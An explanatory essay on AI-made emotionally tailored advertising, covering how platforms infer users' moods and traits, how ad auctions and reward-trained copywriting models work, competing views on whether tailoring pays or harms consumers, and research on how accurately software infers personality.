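# AI-Made Emotionally Tailored Advertising: Whether It Pays and Whom It Harms

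## How AI tailors an advertisement to a person's emotions

In emotionally tailored advertising, software estimates a person's personality or mood from their data, then writes or chooses a message to suit it. Advertisers have long appealed to feelings such as pride, fear and affection, usually with one message for everybody, and online platforms have long let them pick an audience by what people read, search for and buy. Combining these practices lets advertisers use different emotional appeals to sell the same product to different people. Sellers hope that this earns more than ordinary online advertising. Critics worry about buyers' judgement and privacy, and about trust in the feeds and chatbots that carry the advertisements.

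Targeting means choosing who sees an advertisement and when, while tailoring means changing what the advertisement says or shows to suit the person who sees it. A shop that shows the same picture of a boot only to hikers is targeting without tailoring. An emotional advertisement isn't necessarily tailored either. A Christmas commercial about a lonely grandfather may move millions of people, but they all see the same film. This distinction matters when judging whether tailoring pays, because if a warm message works better than a dull one on nearly everybody, the seller can get that benefit from a better writer without using personal data.

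The full process has six steps. A system collects data about a person, infers the person's character or mood, generates an appeal, bids for ad space in an auction, measures the response and learns from the result. In a hypothetical example, Ruth is a 41-year-old Instagram user who has just moved to a new city for work, and a shop sells hiking boots for $150.

### Collecting data and inferring a mood

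Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see in most regions. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see trail photographs from friends, hiking groups or advertisements for boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about subjects such as religion, politics, health or sexual orientation to show people advertisements. Mood is not on its list of excluded subjects, though a conversation about depression would presumably count as health.

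Instagram's new privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). A friend who asks the chatbot how to cheer Ruth up could in principle add to Ruth's profile, the information Meta stores and infers about her. Meta also uses older kinds of data. An overview of its profiling, which European law required it to publish, lists details from people's own profiles, their past reactions to posts and advertisements, and features of the advertisement itself (Meta, 2024).

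A system might use such data to infer a trait, which is a lasting disposition, or a state, which is a passing condition. Years of solo walking holidays might suggest that Ruth is introverted, a trait. Three late-night messages about knowing nobody in the city suggest that she is lonely tonight, a state that may be gone by Friday. A system can gather evidence of a trait for months and use it for years, but it has to infer a state and act on it before the mood passes. Both approaches depend on how often the system guesses correctly.

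Software can also tailor advertisements without first guessing a person's personality or mood. Meta says it predicts how likely a person is to engage with a particular advertisement, and its overview mentions no personality trait or mood. But if lonely people click more often on pictures of groups, a model trained on clicks may learn that pattern from other things lonely people have in common in the data, such as late-night use or few messages. The result could be close to emotional tailoring, even if no one at the company asked for it.

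### Writing the appeal

The boot shop could show everyone "Waterproof boots, $150". For the same boots at the same price, a language model might write "New in town? Our Saturday walks start at the shop door" for a lonely newcomer and "Leave the noise behind" for an introvert. Ruth may well be both lonely and introverted. The first appeal offers company and the second offers quiet, so a person or a model has to decide which guess about her to act on.

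Meta's own writing tool for advertisers is more modest. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the advertiser enters a text, a language model proposes variations, and the advertiser picks, edits or ignores them. An advertisement can run in at most five versions, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often. Ruth would see one of up to five texts that the shop had approved for everyone in its audience.

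### The auction

When Ruth opens Instagram, the app has room for an advertisement and software holds an auction for it. Only advertisers whose chosen audience includes Ruth take part, so targeting comes first. Instagram explains that each advertisement then gets a "total value score" from three factors: the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this person will take the action the advertiser wants, and the quality of the advertisement. The highest score wins, which need not be the highest bid. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction* (2026), a software vendor's guide, gives the usual rough formula:

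total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

Suppose a raincoat seller bids $2.00 for a click from Ruth and the boot shop bids $1.50. The numbers below are invented, and quality is given in dollars so that it can be added.

| Advertisement | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Bid × chance | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat | $2.00 | 2% | $0.040 | $0.010 | $0.050 |
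| Boots, plain text | $1.50 | 2% | $0.030 | $0.010 | $0.040 |
| Boots, tailored text | $1.50 | 3% | $0.045 | $0.010 | $0.055 |

With the plain text, the shop's $1.50 bid loses, and it would have to bid more than $2.00 to win. With the tailored text, the same bid wins, and anything above about $1.33 would have been enough. The platform has a reason to prefer the lower bidder, because if both sellers paid their full bids, a thousand showings of the tailored boots ad would bring in $45, compared with $40 for the raincoat ad.

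An emotional appeal can lower an advertisement's quality term. Instagram reduces the term when people hide an advertisement or when it uses "sensationalized language". If Ruth's neighbours found the line about being new in town creepy and hid the advertisement, and the quality term fell from $0.010 to $0.004, the boots would score $0.049 and lose to the raincoat. The chance of a click is also only a model's prediction, and it doesn't fully reflect how persuasive a new text is until enough people have responded to it.

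Search advertising works similarly. Google combines the bid with measures of quality, including the expected click rate, and does not show advertisements that score below set minimums. Advertisers with better advertisements often pay less per click, according to Google's *About Ad Rank*. Other sellers of advertising space, including OpenAI with ChatGPT, have their own selection systems.

### Measuring the response

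The simplest measure is the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click. If the tailored boot ad appears 10,000 times and 300 people click, the rate is 3%. A conversion is the action the advertiser ultimately wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up. If 12 of those people buy boots and each click costs $1.50, the shop has spent $450 and taken in $1,800, which looks like a return of $4 for every dollar spent.

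Some of the 12 would have bought the boots anyway. To find out how many, the shop could show no advertisement to a similar group of 10,000 people chosen at random. If 9 of them buy boots, the advertisement caused 3 of the 12 purchases, which is called its incremental effect. Those 3 pairs bring in $450, which just covers the clicks and leaves nothing to cover the cost of the boots.

Most published results concern clicks. Jiang and colleagues say they used the click-through rate as a proxy for the conversion rate because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. Their choice is understandable, but a text can be very good at making people curious without making them more likely to buy.

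### Learning from it

The same researchers show how responses can train the writer. Facebook advertisers had long tested several human-written texts with the same picture and the same audience. The researchers arranged these old texts in pairs, marked the one with the higher click-through rate in each, and used the pairs to train a reward model, which is software that scores a new text by how well it is likely to do. A language model then wrote advertisements, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the writer so as to maximise

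predicted performance − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of its starting version. The weights β and α set the size of the penalties for drift and length. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write advertisements that were too long.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either this model or an earlier one, which was trained only to imitate good advertisements. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the new model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). In the auction formula, a gain of that size would let an advertiser bid about 6% less and keep the same score. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations, so part of the gain may have come from the delivery system having more texts to choose from.

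This is good evidence that feedback from clicks improves advertising copy, but it isn't evidence for emotional tailoring. The training pooled the clicks of thousands of people on each text, so the model learned what people respond to on average and nothing about Ruth in particular.

Some marketing software adapts to each person. *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing* (Mills, 2026) reports on Braze, whose software manages other companies' messages to their customers. Its AI agents try different messages, delivery times and frequencies, and adjust them as each customer's behaviour changes. Braze's newest tool requires a control group of customers who get random combinations of the same options. This is a fair test of whether the agent chooses well, but it doesn't show how many customers would have bought without a message, because everyone in the comparison gets one.

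### From Persado to language models

Persado, a New York company, did the most to sell the idea before modern language models. The trade site MarTech dates its start to 2012, while Clancy (2016) says it was spun out of a mobile marketing firm in 2013. Its software suggested wording for emails and advertisements and labeled each phrase with the emotion it was meant to carry. Fortune (2015) reported that the bank Citi was using it. At the time, Persado sorted emotions into 19 categories and had identified 250 ways to say "Call now". The company later settled on 15 emotions in five groups: pride, trust, joy, anticipation and fear. It labels "The clock is ticking" as urgency and "You deserve this!" as gratitude. The labels classify words and phrases, as Persado's *Wheel of Emotions* makes plain, and do not record what a reader feels. Someone who reads "Lucky you", for example, may feel only irritation.

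*How marketers are increasingly using A.I. to persuade you to buy* (Morris, 2020) described software that broke a human-written advertisement into parts such as layout, images and language, generated 16 alternative versions, and measured how test audiences responded. The client then approved the versions to send more widely. In one electronics sale, "You're on our list" did better than "Over before you know it". Assaf Baciu, a co-founder of the company that made the software, credited emotional wording with about 60% of the improvement.

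Much of this was a search for the phrase that worked best with a whole audience or with a segment, such as holders of a certain credit card. A product called Persado One introduced phrases fitted to one person. According to MarTech's *Persado now generates emotionally-targeted marketing messages for individuals*, it built each person's emotional profile only from reactions to earlier campaigns, not purchases or demographics. If Ruth had responded to two emails that played on excitement and ignored three that played on anxiety, her next email would play on excitement. Yet Persado told Morris in 2020 that its tool did not actively track or profile individuals and relied on broad demographic data. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different products.

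Persado's best-known result came from JPMorgan Chase, which signed a five-year contract in 2019 after a pilot. Persado (2019) reported increases in click-through rates "as high as" 450%, or five and a half times the original rate, and Rembert (2019), in *JPMorgan Says Robots Beat Don Draper in Writing Credit Card Ads*, repeated the figure. This figure is the top of a range, comes from the company that sold the service, and counts clicks rather than new cardholders. In the same announcement, Persado described moving from segments to individuals as the next stage of the partnership, so the pilot's gains seem to have come mostly from better wording for groups.

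*Using AI to Personalise Emotionally Appealing Advertisement* (Mogaji, Olaleye and Ukpabi, 2020) proposed a similar system that would use more data, pooling what companies know about a customer's music, pets, hobbies and favourite celebrities. A designer would prepare a template with gaps for the picture, words, colours and music. Software would fill the gaps for each customer, send out the advertisement and use the responses to improve the next round. In the paper's example, a bank offers cash back to all its customers. A single woman with a dog gets an offer on pet expenses with a picture of a dog, if possible of the same breed, while another customer gets an offer on broadband.

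The authors say that nobody had tested the model, and that browsing history may not reflect what moves a person. Their example also changes both the picture and the offer, so if the dog owner responded, the bank could not tell whether the dog had appealed to her emotions or she just had vet's bills to pay. The example relies on her interest in dogs, and the chapter mostly assumes that matching someone's interests will stir their emotions.

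Neither scheme had a cheap way to write new messages. Persado chose from more than a million phrases that its staff had labelled, and Mogaji and colleagues imagined filling a template from existing parts. A language model can write each message from scratch. If a copywriter took ten minutes over each version, a million versions would take more than 80 working years. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a language model could write a million 50-word versions for roughly $700, plus the cost of processing the instructions and profiles.

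A bank's lawyers can't read a million AI-written versions of a credit card offer. Persado (2025) launched a system that looks for legal risks in financial firms' marketing, and promised it would shorten reviews by up to 90%. Testing the messages is also hard. If only one customer sees a message, whether that person clicks is almost no evidence of whether the message was any good. The company has to group the message with others that share some feature, such as an appeal to loneliness, and compare the groups across many people. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes a method by Wreetabrata Kar and co-authors that trains models on a company's past campaigns, so that they can screen new AI-written messages with less live testing.

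## Four answers to whether it pays and whom it harms

Whether emotionally tailored advertising pays and whether it harms people are separate questions. A shop could profit from an advertisement written for lonely newcomers without hurting anybody, or lose money on it while a platform kept a record of who was lonely. People who write about the subject give four answers: that tailoring pays by exploiting people, that it pays by serving them, that it adds little to ordinary advertising, or that it harms people without paying much.

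Whether the advertising pays also depends on whose income is counted. The boot shop gains only from the purchases its advertisement causes, while Instagram earns money from every click the shop buys.

### It pays by exploiting people

The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), made a detailed case for this view. He started from the work of Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued in 1999 that companies will profit from the mistakes people predictably make. A price of $9.99, which many shoppers read as closer to $9 than to $10, plays on a mistake that is common to a great many people. Calo argued that software would let companies find each person's own mistakes:

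1. People predictably act against their own interests, but they differ in how and when they do it.
2. A company that deals with customers through screens can record what each of them does, change what each of them sees, and choose when to approach them.
3. With enough records, software can find the circumstances in which a particular person buys unwisely, even if nobody knows why.
4. Using those circumstances is profitable, and companies that refuse to do so will lose ground to rivals with fewer qualms.
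5. Companies will therefore make more and more of their money by catching people at weak moments, or by creating such moments.

Calo first imagined a company that modelled what a rational customer would do and then searched millions of transactions for departures from the model. He accepted that this was probably infeasible, because a choice that is rational for one person may be foolish for another. A company could instead look for departures from a person's own habits and mark the profitable ones. Suppose Ruth usually takes a week to choose shoes but has twice bought a pair within minutes, both times after midnight. The company could show her boots after midnight without knowing why she buys faster then.

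The same approach can guide the wording. In research that Calo describes, people who follow the crowd see a toothpaste advertised as a best seller, while people who react to scarcity see it advertised with the warning "while supplies last". Good salespeople have always adjusted to each customer, and mass advertising already reached millions, but Calo thought that doing both at once was new and called it the "systemization of the personal".

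The harms he lists can include buying too many cigarettes or too much junk food, paying more than necessary, and losing control of personal information. He also argues that anyone, not just members of groups such as children and the elderly, can be vulnerable for an hour, such as after a long day. Loneliness on a particular night would be another example.

Calo accepts tailoring that helps both the company and the customer, such as a website that adjusts to a visitor's eyesight. He wants courts and regulators to step in only where the two sides' interests clearly diverge, as when a florist charges a customer more because she has just had a fight with her spouse. He admits that some of his argument is speculative. His evidence that companies would behave this way included a patent application and the trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable consumers, but he relied mainly on the profit motive.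 He also relied on research suggesting that willpower declines over a day of decisions, a finding other psychologists have since struggled to replicate.

The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the platform's side. She describes an economic system, "surveillance capitalism", in which companies claim people's experiences as data. They use some of the data to improve their services and turn the rest into predictions of what people will do, which they sell to other businesses. Competition for better predictions led them to collect more kinds of data, including data on personality and emotions. She argues that they eventually found shaping behaviour to be the surest way to predict it.

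Zuboff writes that these companies sell "certainty", and names Google's click-through rate as their first globally successful prediction product. "Certainty" is a strong word, since even with Meta's improved ad-writing tool, people didn't click about 97 of every 100 times they were shown an ad. A prediction can be valuable in an ad auction even if it is wrong about most individuals. A platform can also grow rich from selling predictions that do little for the businesses buying them, so the wealth of Google or Meta is weak evidence that people are easy to influence.

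Campaigners have turned these ideas into demands for new laws. In *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026) set out the position of EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. They say that personalisation systems monitor behaviour to guess when people are tired, stressed or easily influenced, and then adjust what they show. They also say that providers profit from manipulation, while ethical companies suffer for avoiding it. They argue that companies should have to prove their designs are fair, because individuals cannot detect or resist such systems. They credit BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, with being the first civil society group to use the phrase "fairness by design" in this debate. However, their passage about tiredness and stress concerns services that try to keep people scrolling, which is easier than getting them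 to spend $150.

### It pays by serving people

Companies that sell advertising describe the same matching of messages to people as a benefit. Their case, together with the economic theory that supports it, goes like this:

1. People have needs, and finding the right product takes time and effort.
2. A company that knows what someone is looking for can show that person useful offers.
3. Useful advertisements sell more, so buyer and seller both gain.
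4. The revenue pays for services that people can then use cheaply or for nothing.
5. Exploiting people would cost a company the trust that its business depends on, and existing law already deals with companies that try it.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced advertisements for the free version of its chatbot and for an $8-a-month plan, so that more people could use it with fewer limits. It promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users could turn personalisation off. It also ruled out advertisements near subjects such as health, mental health and politics. By August, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the advertising system was using the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, other ChatGPT activity.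 OpenAI argues that people tell ChatGPT what they want, what matters to them and what constraints they face, which makes it easier to show them something relevant.

These statements cover interests and preferences but not mood, so they support relevant offers more than emotional appeals. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and few dismissals of advertisements, which is evidence that users don't mind them. But OpenAI chose the trust measures, and scrolling past an advertisement without reading it doesn't count as dismissing it.

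FEDMA, a European marketing federation, calls the use of consumers' vulnerabilities to personalise offers "an unacceptable practice" in its response to a consultation on the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act (FEDMA, 2025). It argues that existing laws can already deal with this practice, and that another layer of rules would make it harder for small companies and start-ups to grow.

Economists have argued for a century about whether advertising helps buyers. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sorts their answers into three views. On the persuasive view, advertising changes people's tastes and ties them to brands, which lets sellers raise prices. On the informative view, people learn from advertising which products exist, where to find them and what they cost, which helps new companies enter a market and makes it harder for sellers to overcharge. On the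 complementary view, advertising adds something to the product, such as prestige. Bagwell concludes that no single view holds in all settings.

The boot shop's messages show why. "Waterproof boots, $150" is plainly informative. So is "Our Saturday walks start at the shop door", if the walks exist, and Ruth might be glad to hear of them. "Leave the noise behind" gives her almost no information, so anyone who thinks it benefits her has to rely on the complementary view.

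The classic statement of that view is by Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*. They treat an advertisement and its product as complements, like popcorn and films: having one makes the other worth more. People's underlying tastes stay the same, and advertisements are among the things they have tastes about. In simplified notation, let U(x, A) be how well off a person is with an amount x of the product and an amount A of its advertising. The two are complements if

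∂²U / ∂x∂A > 0

which means that more advertising makes an extra unit of the product worth more to the person. The advertisement itself is a "good" if ∂U/∂A > 0, so that people would pay to see it, and a "bad" if ∂U/∂A < 0, so that someone would have to pay them. An advertisement can meet the condition for complements and still be a bad. The invented figures below show what this could mean for Ruth, who values the $150 boots at $140 before she sees any advertisement and at $160 after seeing either of two.

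| What Ruth sees | If she doesn't buy | If she buys | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | $0 | $140 − $150 = −$10 | Doesn't buy |
| One that cheers her up, worth $5 to her | $5 | $5 + $160 − $150 = $15 | Buys |
| One that makes her feel lonelier, costing her $30 | −$30 | −$30 + $160 − $150 = −$20 | Buys |

The shop makes the same sale either way. Compared with seeing no advertisement, Ruth ends up $15 better off with the cheerful one and $20 worse off with the lonely one, although buying the boots was her best choice in both cases. Under this theory, then, buying a product does not show that its advertisement benefited the buyer.

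In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, an interview-based account of their work, Becker and Murphy say that many advertisements cause anxiety, envy or guilt but still raise demand. They argue that television programmes compensate viewers for putting up with such advertisements. The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, replied that most advertising is an economic bad by this test, since people generally have to be compensated or forced to watch it. He agrees that shoes that make someone feel like a basketball star may be worth more to that person than shoes that merely cover the feet. But an advertisement also sells shoes if it makes people discontented with their old ones.

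Free access to ChatGPT could be a generous payment of the same kind. Someone who gets hundreds of dollars' worth of help a year in exchange for seeing a few irritating advertisements has done well. This is probably the sellers' best argument, but it supports advertising in general. To defend emotional tailoring, sellers would have to show that the service depends on the extra revenue from tailoring.

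### It adds little

Other writers doubt that there is much extra revenue. Applied to emotional tailoring, their argument is this:

1. Software's guesses about personality and mood are often wrong, and a correct guess about mood soon goes out of date.
2. A correct guess helps only if the tailored message beats the best single message, and companies can already find wording that works on nearly everyone.
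3. Many advertisements go unseen, and many buyers would have bought anyway, so a small improvement in wording changes few purchases.
4. The people who report large gains usually have something to sell, and outsiders can seldom check their figures.

Tim Hwang, who once worked on public policy at Google, made much of the case for the last two points in his book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020). The book is about programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of most online advertisements. Solis interviewed him for *One Weird Trick for Destroying the Digital Economy* and summarised his claims that the data about consumers are often faulty, that people never see most of the advertisements, and that the ones they do see may not affect sales much. According to Publishers Weekly's article on the book, Hwang also writes that agencies and platforms have "systemic incentives to oversell"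 their advertising space.

In the interview, Hwang described three kinds of people in the industry. Some believe in online advertising on faith. Some privately think it is worthless but have no reason to say so. Others insist it works but say they can't show him the data. He also pointed out Facebook once overstated its video figures by 60 to 80%.

Hwang compared the advertising market to the American mortgage market before the crash of 2008, and expected it to collapse. Barrett (2022), in a scholarly review, found Hwang's evidence of fraud and bad measurement compelling but rejected the comparison. The mortgage market collapsed when borrowers stopped paying, and she saw no equivalent trigger in advertising. She noted that American spending on programmatic display advertisements had grown by more than 10% in 2020. In TVREV's *Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst*, a reviewer of the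 2026 Italian edition wrote that the book now reads as if it came from the Palaeolithic.

Continued growth is evidence against Hwang's forecast but weaker evidence that advertisements work, because he argues that buyers can't tell whether they do. The bigger problem is that his evidence has little to do with tailoring. An advertisement that nobody sees will fail whatever its message, but a company can find out which of two messages sells more by showing them at random to real people.

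Jake Teeny, a marketing professor who studies personalised persuasion, is a better source on tailoring itself. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), he says AI is for now more useful for targeting people with advertisements than for personalising the messages, though he expects this to change if progress continues. The same article reports that individualised messages generally outperform generic ones in studies that use generative AI. Emotional tailoring could still be doubted, because a generic message may be much weaker than the best message a company could write for everyone.

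### It harms people without paying much

If tailoring adds little to sales, it might seem to do little harm. This doesn't follow, because a company has to collect the data before it can learn whether the persuasion works:

1. To tailor an appeal to someone's emotions, a company must gather or infer intimate facts about them.
2. Doing so can harm people whatever they later buy.
3. The gain in sales is small.
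4. The practice continues anyway, because platforms and agencies get paid for the attempt and each advertiser fears falling behind.
5. People therefore bear a real cost for very little benefit, even to sellers.

Calo distinguishes subjective privacy harm, the distress of believing that someone is watching, from objective privacy harm, the use of information against the person it describes. In one of his examples, a man who updates his social media profile after a parent's death cannot know whether he will later see advertisements with a heart-wrenching father-and-son theme. Calo adds that people may spend time and money protecting themselves, for instance by visiting the same shop with different browsers. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat argue that systems built around profiling erode the right to data protection by making mass data collection normal. Hwang told Solis that programmatic advertising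 had "set up a huge surveillance apparatus", though he granted that it had also made services highly accessible.

Calo concedes that people who never suspect anyone is using their information suffer no subjective harm, which is a problem for this position. If the persuasion also fails, nobody has successfully used the information against them. The remaining objections are that the data could leak or reach someone more dangerous, and that taking it is wrong in itself. Zuboff holds something like the second view. La Vie des idées' *Surveil and Predict* explains that she regards the extraction of data from everyday life as dispossession, which would be no less wrong if the resulting advertisements were useless.

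Meta and OpenAI would keep many of the same conversations even if they sold no advertising, because their chatbots need them to reply. Ordinary targeting uses much of the rest. Emotional tailoring is responsible only for what it adds, such as an inference that Ruth is lonely, longer storage, or access for one more company. Those additions could matter a lot, but they are smaller than the whole system that Hwang describes.

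### Common ground

Both critics who fear exploitation and companies that promise useful advertising assume that tailored messages work. Persado promoted its software with the 450% figure, and a critic could quote the same number as a warning. In Scientific American's *Psychological Weapons of Mass Persuasion*, the psychologist Sander van der Linden cites experiments in which messages matched to personality brought 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These results concern him, but he also warns that commercial interests may lead companies to exaggerate or play down what their tools can do.

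Calo suggests in a footnote that doubts about advertising's power to create demand are hard to reconcile with how much companies spend on it. But the spending shows only that advertisers believe in this power, and Hwang argues that they often have poor grounds for that belief. Critics who rely on the sellers' figures have the same problem and may overstate the threat to people's autonomy, since a technique that barely changes what people buy threatens it less.

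A small average effect can still matter. Van der Linden describes an experiment on 61 million Facebook users in which messages encouraging people to vote had an effect of well under 1% but produced about 282,000 extra votes. Those messages weren't tailored to personality, so the experiment is evidence only about scale. But it shows how an effect too small for any single user to notice could still be worthwhile for a platform. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as compulsive gamblers.

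The moral disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. FEDMA and EDRi both condemn the exploitation of vulnerable people. Calo accepts that companies have strong reasons to please their customers, and few critics would object if Ruth heard about a walking group she went on to enjoy. Much of the argument is about how often tailoring helps people like her and how often it exploits them.

### Points in dispute

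Most of the remaining disagreements are about facts, though the one about manipulation is mainly moral.

1. Can software work out a person's personality or mood from their data? Companies that want to write for a mood need to identify it fairly often, while Calo's version needs only a pattern of behaviour.
2. Does a message fitted to the person sell more than the best single message? Beating a mismatched or mediocre message doesn't settle this.
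3. Do chatbots make tailoring more powerful? OpenAI expects people who explain their needs to get more relevant offers. Teeny worries that some people will come to trust a system that seems to understand them and follow its recommendations without question.
4. When does better persuasion become profit? Extra clicks may not mean extra sales, and extra sales may come from a rival that will soon use the same software, a kind of advertising that the economist Alfred Marshall called "combative" and considered wasteful, as Bagwell recounts.
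5. What does growing revenue prove? OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its advertising business had reached a run rate of $1 billion, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Advertisers may be getting good value, or they may be trying out something new that they can't yet measure.
6. When is an emotional appeal manipulation, and what does the buyer lose? Calo asks whether the company gains by leading customers away from their own interests. Becker and Murphy's theory asks whether people would pay to see the advertisement or to avoid it.
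7. How much harm has emotional tailoring actually done, and to whom? The answer depends partly on whether data collection harms people who never find out about it, and on how much of the damage would have happened with ordinary targeting.
8. Does the law already forbid the harmful kind, and how much profit would disappear if regulators enforced it? If the money comes from useful offers, as OpenAI says, strict rules against exploitation should cost sellers little. If it comes from weak moments, as Calo feared, the same rules would be expensive.

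## Can software infer personality and mood from a user's data?

In careful tests, software infers personality traits from people's data only a little better than chance. It infers passing moods less consistently, and does so best when people talk about things that matter to them.

Most of the research on traits concerns the "Big Five": openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low spirits). Psychologists measure these with questionnaires. When researchers call a model accurate, they usually mean that its predictions come close to people's answers about themselves.

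### From Likes to a personality score

The best-known early work is by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They used Facebook Likes, the clicks with which people show that they approve of a band, a brand or a post. Some 58,000 American volunteers shared their Likes, and most of them also took a 20-question personality test. The method had four steps:

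1. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They entered 1 if the person had clicked that Like and 0 if not.
2. They compressed the columns into 100 components, each of which summarised Likes that tended to occur together.
3. Using nine-tenths of the volunteers, they found the weights (α and β) that best reproduced the test scores from the components (C):

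predicted score = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

4. They predicted the scores of the remaining tenth and compared them with the real ones. They repeated this until every volunteer had been in the test group once.

The formula can use a Like to predict a trait even if nobody knows why the two go together. For example, people who liked Hello Kitty tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness. The same method would work for purchases, with a column for each product, or for text, with a column for each word. Shumanov, Cooper and Ewing (2021), in *Using AI predicted personality to enhance advertising effectiveness*, inferred the personalities of 35,264 bank customers from language rather than from social media activity. They focused on each customer's dominant trait, though they noted that most people combine several.

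The usual measure of accuracy is the correlation between predicted and real scores, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Kosinski and colleagues reported 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. They also reported that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time, which is easier than judging the party of a single stranger.

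Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, measured accuracy as agreement with volunteers' own answers about their personality. The correlation was 0.56 for predictions from Likes and 0.49 for ratings by Facebook friends. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend and 300 to beat a spouse. But each friend had filled in only a 10-question form, and would also know things the form didn't ask about, such as whether the volunteer had just moved to a new city.

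Later reviews lowered expectations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that two early meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies of personality prediction and of messages matched to personality. It found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality scores between people, and that reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorous a study was, not on the type of model or data.

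A weak study can look impressive if its data contains the answers the models are supposed to infer. PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* describes models that appeared to be good at detecting personality types from people's posts, but many of the posts named the writer's type. When the researchers hid those mentions, the models' performance dropped sharply.

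The kind of data matters too, since many people read far more online than they write. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, a study of Reddit users, reports a correlation of 0.33 for personality predictions based on what people wrote and 0.13 for those based on what they read. The 0.13 measures agreement with another model's predictions, so agreement with a real questionnaire could be lower still.

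### What 5% is worth to an advertiser

The share of variance that a model predicts is the square of the correlation, so 5% corresponds to a correlation of √0.05, or about 0.22. Suppose the boot shop wants to show "Leave the noise behind" to the more introverted half of its audience and an advertisement for group walks to the more extraverted half. If real and predicted scores both follow the usual bell curve, the chance of putting a person in the correct half is

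½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. With r = 0.22, this comes to about 57%, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

Now suppose that the right message earns the shop $1 more per person than a neutral one, and the wrong message earns $1 less. With perfect knowledge of 1,000 people, the shop would gain $1,000. With the model, it gains $570 and loses $430, which leaves $140, or 14% of what perfect knowledge would bring. The same calculation for other accuracy figures gives:

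| Source of the figure | Correlation | Variance predicted | People in the correct half | Share of the perfect gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perla and colleagues, pooled studies | 0.22 | 5% | 57% | 14% |
| Low end of the earlier meta-analyses | 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 19% |
| Kosinski and colleagues, openness | 0.43 | 18% | 64% | 28% |
| Youyou and colleagues, Likes | 0.56 | 31% | 69% | 38% |

The result depends heavily on how much a wrong message loses. If it loses nothing, the shop earns 57% of what perfect tailoring would earn, compared with 50% if it chose messages by coin toss. If a wrong message loses twice as much as a right one earns, tailoring at this accuracy loses money.

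A shop might make fewer mistakes by tailoring only where the prediction is strongest. At a correlation of 0.22, of the 10% of people with the highest predicted extraversion, about 66% are in the more extraverted half. But the shop would then have far fewer people to tailor for.

Part of the error also comes from the questionnaires. When people took Kosinski and colleagues' openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. If every questionnaire were that unreliable, a measured correlation of 0.22 would imply a correlation of about 0.32 with the underlying trait, and the 57% would become 60%.

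### Language models and conversations

With a language model, researchers can skip the training step and ask for a personality score based on someone's words. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) tested this on Facebook posts using two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average correlation was 0.29, about the same as in the early meta-analyses of purpose-built models.

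Studies of spoken language have produced conflicting results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three language models on transcripts of interviews in which American adults discussed recent emotional and social experiences. For every model and every Big Five trait, the correlation between the model's scores and the participants' measured personality was 0.25 or lower. One model was tested repeatedly, and its scores were consistent but not accurate.

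Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got much better results from seven commercial models, using daily video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever came to mind. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, or better. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the study had just over 160 participants and did not directly test the models against friends or family, so the comparison relies on earlier research.

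Wright and colleagues got their best results by averaging several models' scores. Zhu and colleagues assessed each model separately and relied on a 10-question personality test, which they admit may miss nuances. These differences may explain some of the gap. Neither study used people's requests for help with emails, recipes and homework, the kind of text a chatbot company has most of.

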